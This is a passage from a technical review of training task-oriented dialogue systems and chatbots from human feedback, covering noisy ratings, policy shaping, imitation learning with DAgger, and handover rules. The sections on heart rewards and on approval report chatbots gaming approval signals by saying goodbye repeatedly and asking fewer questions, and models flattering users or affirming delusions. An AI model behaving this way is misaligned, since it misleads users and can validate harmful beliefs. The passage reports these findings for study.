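marks to gain as much confidence as the other manager gains from one. If a quarter of the marks are wrong, each wrong mark cancels a correct one and only half of the marks count, so it needs about 5.4 on average.

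Four conditions would separate the two effects: a judge who is always right and one who is right 75% of the time, each tested with $C$ set to 0.95 and to 0.75. Griffith and colleagues varied the judge's reliability and the assumed $C$ separately in their experiments with games.

Measuring how reliable people's scores are requires a study with real people. *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Parser* (2021) describes a dialogue system whose real users score every response, and those scores contribute to the reward. Adding a policy-shaping arm to such a study would test whether the 2016 curves keep the same order when people give the scores.

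### A measure made of the judge's own marks

Turn-level accuracy is calculated from the same kind of mark that trains the manager. This is not a problem if the judge is always right, but if the judge is sometimes wrong, a manager could score well by repeating the judge's mistakes. If the judge were right 75% of the time, and the errors were random and also occurred in the tests, even a perfect manager would score only 75%.

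The measure also covers only replies to confirm questions. A manager might improve on these and get worse at answering ordinary questions about prices, and neither turn-level accuracy nor the completion rate would necessarily show it. For a broader measure, the researchers could compare every reply in the test dialogues with what the rule-based expert, which handles both simulators perfectly, would have done in the same state. In a study with human judges, someone who gave none of the training marks could rate the test dialogues.

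A smaller doubt is whether the policy-shaping managers kept learning during tests. Shah and colleagues turned off updates to the network's parameters, but they don't mention the table of marks. If the table continued to collect marks, these managers learned from 3,000 dialogues per round instead of 2,000, including 1,000 with the test users. The manager that matched 5,000 expert dialogues would then have needed about 15,000 dialogues, not 10,000. Freezing the table during tests would rule this out.

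### What made policy shaping faster

All three arms use the judge's marks, so the experiment compares ways of using the marks but doesn't measure what the marks add to the task reward. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2016 study for the claim that learning from feedback on each turn takes fewer dialogues than learning from a success reward alone, but the 2016 paper reports no arm with the task reward alone.

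The claim is probably true for Sim2, where the task reward gives the manager little reason to prefer the right answer. The manager would learn more from the task reward if users were less patient. For example, if half of the users hung up after a wrong answer and all other dialogues succeeded, a wrong answer would lower the task reward by one point on average, half of the 2-point difference between success and failure. The difference between a positive and a negative mark in reward shaping is also one point. The missing arm would therefore be most informative with two versions of Sim2, one that ignores wrong answers and one that sometimes hangs up after them.

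The arms also explore differently. The reward-shaping manager usually takes its most probable action, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$, whose value Shah and colleagues do not give, it takes a random one. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, there are 20 actions, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 5% and a wrong one 60%. The reward-shaping manager at first tries the right answer on 0.1/20 = 0.5% of confirm questions, while a manager that samples from the network's probabilities tries it on 5%. The sampling manager would therefore get its first positive mark ten times sooner, even if both used marks equally well.

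So exploration could account for part of the gap between reward shaping and policy shaping. To find out how much, the researchers could let the reward-shaping manager also sample from its network's probabilities. Any remaining gap would be due to how the two methods use the marks.

The size of the marks may matter too. Shah and colleagues report reward shaping only with marks of ±0.5. Griffith and colleagues tried rewards of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the best for each game, which was 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for Frogger. Larger marks might have taught the restaurant manager faster, but collecting marks would then have earned it more reward than finishing the task. Without results for other sizes, it is unclear whether reward shaping is slow in general or only with marks of ±0.5.

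### Whether the network learned the answer

Google's patent claims a version of policy shaping in which the network trains on the reward at the end of the dialogue, while the marks go into a separate table that adjusts the network's probabilities. If the 2016 manager worked the same way, the table may hold most of what it learned about answering confirm questions.

If the network still gives the right answer a probability of 5% after training, the manager would be right one time in 20 without the table. With the table, it will be right almost every time if the table holds many positive marks for that answer and many negative ones for every other action in the same state. The network may have learned some of the correction, but the published accuracies are for the network and table together.

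This is not necessarily a problem, because a developer can keep using the table. But Shah and colleagues expect the table to become unwieldy as marks accumulate, and in a state with no marks, the manager falls back on the network's usual choice. Reward shaping makes slower progress but changes the network itself, so its improvements might carry over better to such states.

Two more tests would clarify this. The first is to switch off the table after training and test the network alone. The second is to withhold all marks for certain states, such as those in which exactly two restaurants match, and compare all three arms on confirm questions in those states.

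### Follow-ups by the same researchers

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published. In later work, its three authors changed the kind of feedback instead of testing policy shaping again. They all contributed to *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2018), in which expert users first correct the system at each turn. Because such corrections are costly, users then give feedback only at the end of each dialogue.

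Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) tested a cinema-ticket booking system on people in *Bootstrapping a Neural Conversational Agent with Dialogue Self-Play, Crowdsourcing and On-Line Reinforcement*. The system first learned from simulated dialogues reworded by crowd workers, then trained for 10,000 dialogues with a simulated user. Crowd workers rated its turns from 1 to 5. The training with the simulated user improved the ratings of conversations with both the simulated user and people, but those with people were still rated lower. The researchers suggest that people used wording or took the conversation in directions that the system had not met. They write that further learning from users can close this gap, but they did not test this.

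Jhunjhunwala, Bryant and Shah (2020), in *Multi-Action Dialog Policy Learning with Interactive Human Teaching*, come closer to answering the question about the network. Human trainers talked to a system that found hotels and restaurants, and at each turn they picked the best of five proposed replies. The network then learned from the replies they picked and rated highly. For the test, the researchers switched off human selection, so the network chose its own replies.

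On tasks involving both a hotel and a restaurant, success rose from 34% to 85% when trainers chose their messages from a list of labelled sentences, and from 66% to 77% when they typed freely. Each figure comes from about 100 dialogues, so the first improvement is far too large to be due to chance, while the second is only about 1.7 standard errors. The test shows that a network can retain what people teach it, at least when the system understands their messages correctly. But a trainer who picks a reply shows the network what to do, while a −1 only marks the last reply as wrong, so the 2016 marks might have carried over to the network less well.

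## Learning from real people's ratings

Unlike the simulated judge in the 2016 experiment, people make mistakes and often give no rating. Researchers have also usually asked for one rating at the end of a conversation, which doesn't show which reply went wrong.

### A telephone system trained by its callers

In their 2011 telephone trial, Gašić and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on people's ratings. The system helped callers find restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge, with about 400 venues and up to ten attributes each. The 252 participants received tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing service. A typical task was to find a pub that had a television and allowed children, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. After the call, participants pressed 1 if they thought they had completed the task and 0 if not. The policy gained 20 points for a 1 and lost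 one point for every turn. It was random at first and changed after each of the 2,960 calls.

In one early call, the system suggested a pub, and the caller asked whether it allowed children, the same kind of question as the one about Sakoon's lunch menu. The system replied with the pub's phone number. When the caller repeated the question, the system asked whether they were looking for something with children, and it ended by confirming a search for a French restaurant. About a week later, a caller with the same requirements got the right pub and all three details within a few turns.

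After 680 calls, callers reported success with the policy that learned from people about as often as with one trained on a simulated user. The difference was not statistically significant, although a difference of about 5 percentage points could go undetected in samples of this size. Gašić and colleagues suggest that learning from people brought no improvement because the simulator, which had taken several person-years to develop, already matched real users closely.

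### Exploring without taking obviously bad actions

The system learned quickly partly because its problem was small. It summarised each conversation in four values and chose among eleven actions. It also used a Gaussian process, which estimates each action's return and how uncertain that estimate is. Data from one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones, so the system learns from each call about states that did not occur in it.

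To choose an action, the system draws a random value for each one from a bell curve set by its estimated return and uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the estimated returns are 10 points for offering a pub, 9 for asking about the area and 2 for saying goodbye, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1. The system will ask about the area about 38% of the time, because that might be better than offering a pub, but it will practically never say goodbye. Once it has learned enough to reduce the first two standard deviations to 0.5, it will ask about the area only 8% of the time. A system that explores by choosing actions at random would say goodbye as often as it tried anything else.

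In 1,000 simulated training sessions, rewards varied less with this method than with one that usually took the action that looked best and sometimes explored an uncertain one. It can't protect the first callers, because the system doesn't yet know which actions are bad. But it explores most where the policy has the least experience, which is useful when a caller does something unfamiliar. This works only if the system's summary of the conversation distinguishes the unfamiliar situation from ordinary ones.

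### Why ratings become less informative

Gašić and colleagues compared callers' ratings with a program's check of whether the system had given all the information in the assigned task.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| System completed the full task | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
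| Reported success after a complete task | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Reported success after an incomplete task | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Callers easily noticed failures when the system behaved erratically, but rated most incomplete dialogues as successful when it behaved sensibly. A better policy's failures were probably also less obvious, since it is more likely to omit a postcode than to recommend the wrong pub.

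These errors reduce the policy's incentive to finish the task. Completing it is worth 20 points with perfect ratings, but only 20 × (0.94 − 0.68) = 5.2 points on average with the simulator-trained policy's ratings. Each extra question deducts one point, so asking one raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of completion by more than about 19 percentage points, instead of 5.

The errors mostly affect positive ratings. With the simulator-trained policy, users were only 1.4 times as likely to give a 1 after a complete task as after an incomplete one, but more than five times as likely to give a 0 after an incomplete task as after a complete one. Policy shaping with a single consistency value $C$ would weight both ratings equally, although negative ratings should count for more.

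Some of the apparent errors may come from the assigned tasks. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who forgets to ask for a restaurant's address and reports success after getting everything they did ask for, while the program records a failure. Real customers choose their own goals, so this kind of disagreement should be less common outside experiments.

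In simulation, Gašić and colleagues found that giving the policy a wrong reward 30% of the time lowered success far more than speech-understanding error rates of up to 50%. A 30% error rate is realistic for callers' ratings, since only 1,362 of 1,952 (70%) agreed with whether the task was fully completed. A policy trained on those 1,362 dialogues did better with a simulated user than one trained on all 1,952.

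The ratings also became a less reliable measure of progress. After about 1,500 calls, reported success and task completion no longer moved together. Performance seemed to rise and fall in cycles of about 1,500 calls, but the trial covered only two cycles, and speech recognition was worse in the later calls. At the same level of recognition errors, the policy did better in the second half of the trial than in the first.

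### Asking only when the outcome is uncertain

Su and colleagues reduced both the number of ratings and the effect of wrong ones. In their restaurant system, a neural network converts each finished dialogue into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process then compares these numbers with those of earlier rated dialogues and predicts the probability $p$ that the user would report success:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

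Here $\mu$ is the dialogue's estimated score, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If $\mu$ is 1.5, $p$ is 91% when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 75% when $\sigma$ is 2.

The system asks the user for a rating when $p$ is between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it uses its own prediction as the reward. It asks more often during the first 50 dialogues, when it has few earlier dialogues to compare them with. The model also allows for wrong ratings, so one unusual rating among many similar dialogues has little effect.

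Over 850 dialogues, the system that asked for ratings selectively requested about 150 on average, while a system that learned directly from users' ratings needed all 850. Both did about equally well between dialogues 400 and 500. Between dialogues 500 and 850, users reported success 90.9% of the time with the selective system and 87.1% with the other, a statistically significant difference. A third system discarded every dialogue in which the user's rating disagreed with the program's check. It needed about 700 dialogues to collect 500 usable ones and reached only 85.0%. It also required the user's goal as input, which a live system usually doesn't have.

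All these success rates come from users' own reports, so they may be too high in the same way as the 2011 ratings. The prediction model also misses many failures. In the 2,096 dialogues where it didn't trigger a rating request, it correctly classified only 52% of the 204 that users considered unsuccessful, and the rest earned the full reward for success.

The system could easily miss an unanswered question about lunch. Dialogue length was one of the most prominent features in the 64 numbers, and a short, polite dialogue with one ignored question may look much like a successful one. If so, the system will be confident and won't ask the user for a rating.

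### Getting more from a few real dialogues

A developer can also use real dialogues to train a model of the user, then train the policy in conversations with that model. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) does this for booking cinema tickets. Its user model is a small neural network, first trained on 280 recorded dialogues, that predicts the user's next act, the reward and whether the conversation ends. The policy and the user model both learn from each new dialogue with a person, and the policy then trains in several simulated dialogues.

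Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, added a way to decide when to involve people. Their method selects a type of user goal that the policy often fails or has rarely tried, then runs simulated dialogues with that goal. If at least two thirds succeed, the policy learns from those dialogues. If at most a third succeed, a person takes over the system's part and demonstrates what to do, which uses two units of the budget because it involves two people. If the success rate is in between, the policy talks to a person, which uses one unit.

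Each agent in the second study had a budget of 200 units. The table shows success rates during training with people, who reported at the end of each dialogue whether the system had booked the right tickets.

| Agent | Round 100 | Round 150 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues: real dialogues only | 0.0% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| With 5 simulated dialogues per real one | 46.2% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
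| With 10 simulated dialogues per real one | 55.6% | 64.2% | 73.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: real dialogues only | 30.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| With 5 simulated dialogues per real one | 42.0% | 54.7% | 66.9% |
| With selected goals and demonstrations | 75.4% | 78.7% | 76.3% |

The last agent's large lead at round 100 is partly due to timing. Its method uses more of the budget early, about 150 of the 200 units in the first half if training lasts 200 rounds. If the other agents spread their budgets evenly, they had used only 100 by then. By round 200, the last agent's lead over the agent with five simulated dialogues had fallen from 33 to 9 points. The exact gains are uncertain because each result averages only two training runs, and agents with the same basic design differed by 7 to 9 points between the two studies at round 200.

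The user model had to be updated throughout training to provide a lasting benefit. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues used an ordinary simulator in place of people and compared versions with ten practice dialogues per round. After 300 rounds, the policy succeeded in 78.4% of dialogues with an updated user model, 64.1% with one that stayed fixed after the initial training, and 64.8% without a user model. At round 100, the fixed model had raised success from 42.6% to 58.8%, but this benefit had disappeared by round 300. A policy trained on ten times as many dialogues with the ordinary simulator succeeded in 83.6%.

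In some of the published example dialogues, the system asked which cinema the user wanted, and the user asked which ones were available. After 100 rounds of training, Peng and colleagues' agent trained only on real dialogues ignored the user's question and kept repeating its own, while the agent with ten simulated dialogues per real one completed a booking with a person. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the agent with five simulated dialogues still failed on the question after 200 rounds, while the agent with demonstrations answered it. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often each agent handled the question successfully.

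A learned user model can learn to ask an unexpected question as soon as real users ask it, if its list of acts includes one for that question. Selecting goals is harder in practice. Researchers can assign goals to paid participants, but a cinema can't choose which tickets its customers want.

### What silence means

People who rate individual actions leave many unrated. In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, the volunteers first rated moves without being told what silence meant. The researchers then told half of them that the player would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism.

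Marks from the volunteers who expected silence to count as approval were the least useful. They led to average scores of 447 and 371 on the two boards, compared with 459 and 410 for the other group, and 462 and 413 without any guidance. The instructions asked the first group to press "correct" only when they were sure a move was the best one, so these volunteers may have left many good moves unmarked. Yet the algorithm worked best when it treated silence as approval, so the instructions that produce useful marks need not describe the best way to interpret missing ones.

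Cederborg and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which people used praise both to evaluate what the learner had just done and to encourage it. Adding a separate button for encouragement made this mixed use less common. A dialogue system that collects only thumbs-up ratings can't distinguish encouragement from evaluation.

### Hearts as a reward

Language-model assistants have an enormous number of potential raters, but almost all of them give no feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can add a heart to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had one. Replies without a heart therefore counted as negative examples, whereas in Pac-Man it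 worked best to treat silence as positive.

The predictions were useful for comparing different versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave hearts. Han and colleagues then used the prediction as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions in live use, with at least a million user messages each:

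| | No reward for hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 95% interval for the smaller increase is about 0.7% to 18.7%, calculated as if every message were independent. Since one user can send many messages, the real uncertainty is larger, and the smaller increase may be due to chance.

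The model said goodbye more often because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This could be a serious problem with unfamiliar requests, when asking what the user means is often the best response.

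Users gave more hearts mainly in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The replies became more cheerful but not longer. The prediction model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering such examples out of its training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but did not test this.

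### Complaints in conversation logs

Users also give feedback in words, for instance by rephrasing a request or asking for something the reply left out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of which was negative, and praise was rare.

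Extracting this feedback automatically is difficult. In these conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was also a questionable reward, because requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues report that simply training a model towards praised replies and away from criticised ones can make it worse.

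They then tried using the content of the complaints. They gave a stronger language model each criticised reply along with the user's complaint, had it rewrite the reply, and trained another model on the rewrites. This improved the trained model's answers to short test questions written by researchers, but not to the longer, more complex requests in WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underestimate the value of feedback because the automatic judges miss the improvements. They had two language models revise replies from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But in cases where only the revision that used the complaint solved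 the problem, a language-model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

In another test, the researchers inserted errors into replies and had the larger model judge pairs of revisions, only one of which fixed the error. The model chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. Users can therefore notice mistakes that an automatic judge is especially likely to miss, which is the main reason to involve them when a system encounters unfamiliar behaviour.

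The results for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted errors. A revision counted as successful if it addressed the complaint, which favours the model that had read the complaint. Human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic assessment on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for inserted errors. The study used the feedback to revise individual replies and did not train a model on it.

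Even accurate feedback may apply to only one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that every pasta recipe should be vegan. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should affect replies to all users. A developer could store each of the others in a memory for the user who made it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) distinguishes such memories from methods that change the model's parameters. The 2016 manager had a similar separation between its table of marks and its network.

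### Approval and flattery

Training on approval can also teach an assistant to agree with users when it shouldn't. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, calls this a predictable result of preference ratings that reward affirmation. Its examples include overly flattering updates that OpenAI withdrew, and conversations in which assistants kept affirming users' delusions.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 models, which protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took. The comparison also found that preference datasets reward such behaviour, but evidence on which stage of training causes it is mixed. Researchers often measure sycophancy by counting how often a model changes its answer after a user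 objects. These changes are hard to interpret because the model may have given too much weight to the objection or may already have been unsure of its answer.

Han and colleagues showed that training on hearts made replies more cheerful, but they didn't report whether the model agreed with false statements more often. To find out, they could ask all three versions questions with known answers, have a user dispute the correct answers, and count how often each version changes its answer.

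Users disagree about flattery, so asking them whether they mind it would not be enough to solve the problem. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users expressed serious concern about flattery in about 9.5% of the discussions. One concern was that it could validate harmful thoughts. Other users welcomed the validation, and one credited it with improving her mental health. For factual questions and tasks such as booking a table, developers can check the outcome separately and use approval only to choose between correct replies.

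## Corrections that show the right action, and when to ask for one

When someone corrects a reply instead of only marking it as wrong, the system doesn't have to search for the right one. Suppose a dialogue manager has 50 possible actions, exactly one of them is right, and it has no information about which. A correction identifies the right action for that state. A mark of −1 rules out one action and leaves 49, so a manager that tries the actions one after another needs 25.5 attempts on average.

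Information theory puts a number on this difference. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so the right action out of 50 is worth $\log_2 50$ = 5.6 bits. If the manager's choice has a probability $p$ of being right, a reliable mark is worth on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With $p$ = 1/50, a mark gives 0.14 bits, a fortieth of what a correction gives. When only two equally likely actions remain, a mark and a correction each give one bit. Corrections therefore save the most work on unfamiliar behaviour, where the manager has the least information about which action is right.

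Written criticism falls in between. If a user complains that the system ignored a question about lunch, and four of the 50 actions mention lunch, the complaint provides 3.6 bits of information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the three kinds of feedback in the same order and adds that demonstrations are the most expensive to collect. Like praise, corrections can make other, equally good actions less likely.

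### Corrections in the states the policy reaches

An expert's own dialogues contain few mistakes, so a dialogue manager that copies them has few examples of how to recover from one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows this with a racing game in which a program learned to steer from a person's driving. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge.

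Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the researcher records each state with the expert's action.
2. A policy learns to predict the expert's action from the state.
3. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
4. The expert labels every state the policy reached with the action they would have taken there.
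5. The researcher adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains the policy again.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for several rounds, and the researcher keeps the version that does best in validation. In the restaurant search, the manager might respond to the question about Sakoon's lunch menu by offering Sakoon again, and the user then repeats the question. The expert labels both states with `inform(restaurant_name=Sakoon, meal=lunch)`. The second state, a repeated question after an irrelevant offer, would never occur in the expert's own dialogues.

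Two bounds show how this limits compounding error. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ turns, with each turn costing at most 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. Copying the expert's dialogues guarantees only

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is how often the policy departs from the expert in the states the expert visits. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, then

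$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With ten turns and an error rate of 2%, the first bound allows an extra cost of 2. If the expert can repair any mistake on the next turn, $u$ is about 1 and the second bound allows only 0.2. DAgger gets this advantage by teaching the policy to recover from mistakes. If users hang up after a wrong answer and every remaining turn counts as lost, the policy can't recover, and $u$ can be as high as 10, which would make the second bound 2 as well.

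The two error rates are also measured in different states. Conversations that have already gone wrong are probably harder to handle, so a 2% error rate may take more training to reach in the policy's own states than in the expert's. The proof that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate in its own states assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A player that only copied this expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and its games contained no example of standing right in front of one. DAgger's player also got stuck in early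 rounds, but the expert labelled those states and the player learned to get free.

### Teaching a ticket-booking system in three stages

*Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2018) applied the same procedure to booking cinema tickets. Its neural network reads the user's sentences, keeps an estimate of the user's goal (the film, cinema, date, time and number of tickets), and chooses the system's next act. The network first learned from 100,000 dialogues between a rule-based system and an agenda-based simulated user, after people had rewritten the wording.

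In the teaching stage, the network talked only to a simulated user, which had the correct goal available, although Liu and colleagues describe the teacher as an expert user. After each turn, the network received the correct goal wherever its estimate was wrong. These corrections concern what the user wants, so they teach the network to choose better actions only indirectly. In the final stage, the network learned by REINFORCE from a reward of 15 points for a successful booking, minus one point per turn.

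After the first stage of training, the network got the user's whole goal right 84.6% of the time on recorded test dialogues. In live conversations with the simulated user, which now also used unfamiliar sentences, accuracy fell to 50.5%. It rose to 67.5% after 500 taught dialogues, and reinforcement learning improved it further. Success in booking tickets rose during both the teaching and the reinforcement learning.

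Crowd workers also read 100 dialogues between each version of the system and the simulated user, and rated the system's turns from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.99 after the first stage to 4.38 after 1,000 taught dialogues and 4.60 after reinforcement learning, though none of these dialogues involved a human user.

The order of the stages matters. A network that began with reinforcement learning alone had a very low success rate after 10,000 dialogues, since it had to learn both to understand sentences and to choose actions from the same sparse reward. A network that skipped the teaching stage had the shortest successful dialogues because it mainly completed the easy bookings.

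The fall from 84.6% to 50.5% came from both new wording and states that the network reached through its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not report a comparison with 500 extra dialogues conducted by the rule-based system in the new wording, so it is hard to separate the benefit of correcting the network's own conversations from the benefit of more varied sentences. Still, 500 dialogues amount to only 0.5% of the original collection's size, so well-chosen examples had a larger effect than their number suggests.

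### Handing a request to a person

Expert time is too expensive to spend on every turn, so a live system needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose a person's answer costs $c$ and a wrong answer from the system costs $w$. If the system's answer is right with probability $p$, its expected cost is $(1-p)w$, and handing over is cheaper when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{w}$$

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a handover, the system should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. That chance is hard to estimate for a request unlike any in training.

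Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Learning from Scratch for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, built such a rule into a customer-service system that picks its replies from a list. A network condenses the conversation into a vector and uses it to compute the mean and spread of 20 random numbers. The system draws these numbers 50 times, and each draw gives a different set of probabilities for the replies. If the probabilities change a lot between draws, the choice depends on chance and the system should not trust it.

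Wang and colleagues measure the disagreement by comparing each draw's probabilities with the average over all draws, using the mean of the KL divergences in both directions. The system hands over to a person if this disagreement averages more than 0.3. For example, if half the draws favour one of two replies by 90% to 10% and the other half favour the other reply as strongly, the disagreement is 0.44 and a person answers. If the draws are split 70% to 30% instead, the disagreement is only 0.08 and the system answers.

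The system needs a second test because a barely trained network gives all replies similar probabilities in every draw, so the draws agree. The system also hands over if the most probable reply has an average probability below 0.3. Both thresholds are lenient. A trained system that is evenly split between two replies passes both tests and answers, with only an even chance of being right. By the cost rule, a cut-off of 0.3 suits a business for which a wrong answer costs only 1.4 times as much as a handover.

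After a handover, a member of staff picks one of the system's best candidate replies or writes a new one, which the system adds to its list. The network then trains on that example once.

### What the handovers achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of rule-generated dialogues, each covering more kinds of request than the one before. The first includes only questions about products, payment and delivery. The second adds questions about whether a product meets a condition, such as supporting Android. These have the same form as the question about Sakoon's lunch menu. The later sets add product comparisons, after-sales problems and emotional remarks. The staff's answers came from the generated dialogues, so no people took part.

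The table shows results on the widest set as shares of all the system's turns, calculated from the published accuracies and handover rates. The memory network is an ordinary reply-picking system that always answers. The frozen system hands some turns over to staff but learns nothing from the test dialogues, while the learning system trains on every staff answer.

| Training set | System | Right | Wrong | Handed over |
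|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Memory network | 50.5% | 49.5% | – |
| First | Frozen system | 45.6% | 12.4% | 42.0% |
| First | Learning system | 20.2% | 0.4% | 79.4% |
| Fourth | Memory network | 77.4% | 22.6% | – |
| Fourth | Frozen system | 63.0% | 5.0% | 32.0% |
| Fourth | Learning system | 37.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |

With training on the first set, handovers removed three quarters of the memory network's errors, while the share of right answers fell by only five percentage points. The learning system is right 98.1% of the time when it answers, but it achieves this by answering only a fifth of the time. It is cheaper to run than the frozen system only if a wrong answer costs at least 3.1 times as much as a handover. With training on the fourth set, the break-even ratio is about 6.3.

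Learning from staff did not reduce the system's need for them. Wang and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what a network learned from old ones, so staff have to teach familiar answers again. Retesting the learning system on the first set would check this, but they report no such test.

A system that started with random weights and learned from staff from the beginning did better. It trained on the 20,000 dialogues of the widest set, which mixed familiar and new requests. Staff had to supply 61.6% of the replies, or about 76,000 answers if the system speaks half of the utterances. After training, it handed over 24.1% of test turns to staff and was right on 99.9% of the rest, so it answered about 76% of all turns correctly without help. A different network, trained on every reply in the same dialogues, needed more labelling but answered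 all test turns itself and was right on 96.7%.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar questions

The frozen system trained on the first set was wrong on 21.4% of the turns it chose to answer. Both of its tests rely on the network's own output, and training shapes that output only for conversations like those in the training data.

In the earlier price example, the small random weights on the unfamiliar question lowered the probability of offering the same two restaurants only from 94.7% to about 93%. A rule that hands the conversation to a human when this probability is below 30%, or even below 90%, would not stop the offer.

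Drawing random numbers may not reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues reason that a conversation unlike the training data should produce a wide spread, but nothing in training enforces this. The network computes the spread from its summary of the conversation, so an unfamiliar question that hardly changes the summary also hardly changes the spread. A developer could instead train several networks from different starting weights and hand over when their choices differ. In the price example, though, random weights of this size would not change which action any network ranks highest, so all of them would make the same offer with high confidence.

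More varied training can increase the number of confident errors. When Wang and colleagues trained on the second set instead of the first, the frozen system handed over less often (down from 42.0% to 35.5%), but its wrong answers rose from 12.4% to 14.6% of all turns. This is what one would expect if the system's confidence grew faster than its competence, though the difference may be due to chance in training.

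For a manager that works with dialogue acts, counting them would catch many of these cases. A developer can record how often each act, or each pair of consecutive acts, occurred in training and have the manager hand over when the count is close to zero. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, this would have flagged the lunch question at once, because Sim1 never produced a confirm act. Free text can't be counted so exactly, so a system has to measure how different a conversation is from earlier ones, as the Gaussian process in the Cambridge telephone system does.

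Staff should also review a random sample of the confident answers, because otherwise they see only the requests that the system has already identified as difficult. If 21% of the confident answers are wrong, staff could estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points from a sample of 200.

### Corrections for language-model agents

On-policy distillation is the closest counterpart of DAgger for language models. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. As in DAgger, the corrections cover the student's own attempts, but they come from a model, and developers of the most capable systems may have no stronger teacher.

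Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the student act as its own teacher, with the advantage of hindsight. The model answers a question $x$ and receives written feedback $f$, such as an error message. It then processes its original answer again with the feedback in its prompt. For each possible token $y_t$, the training weight is

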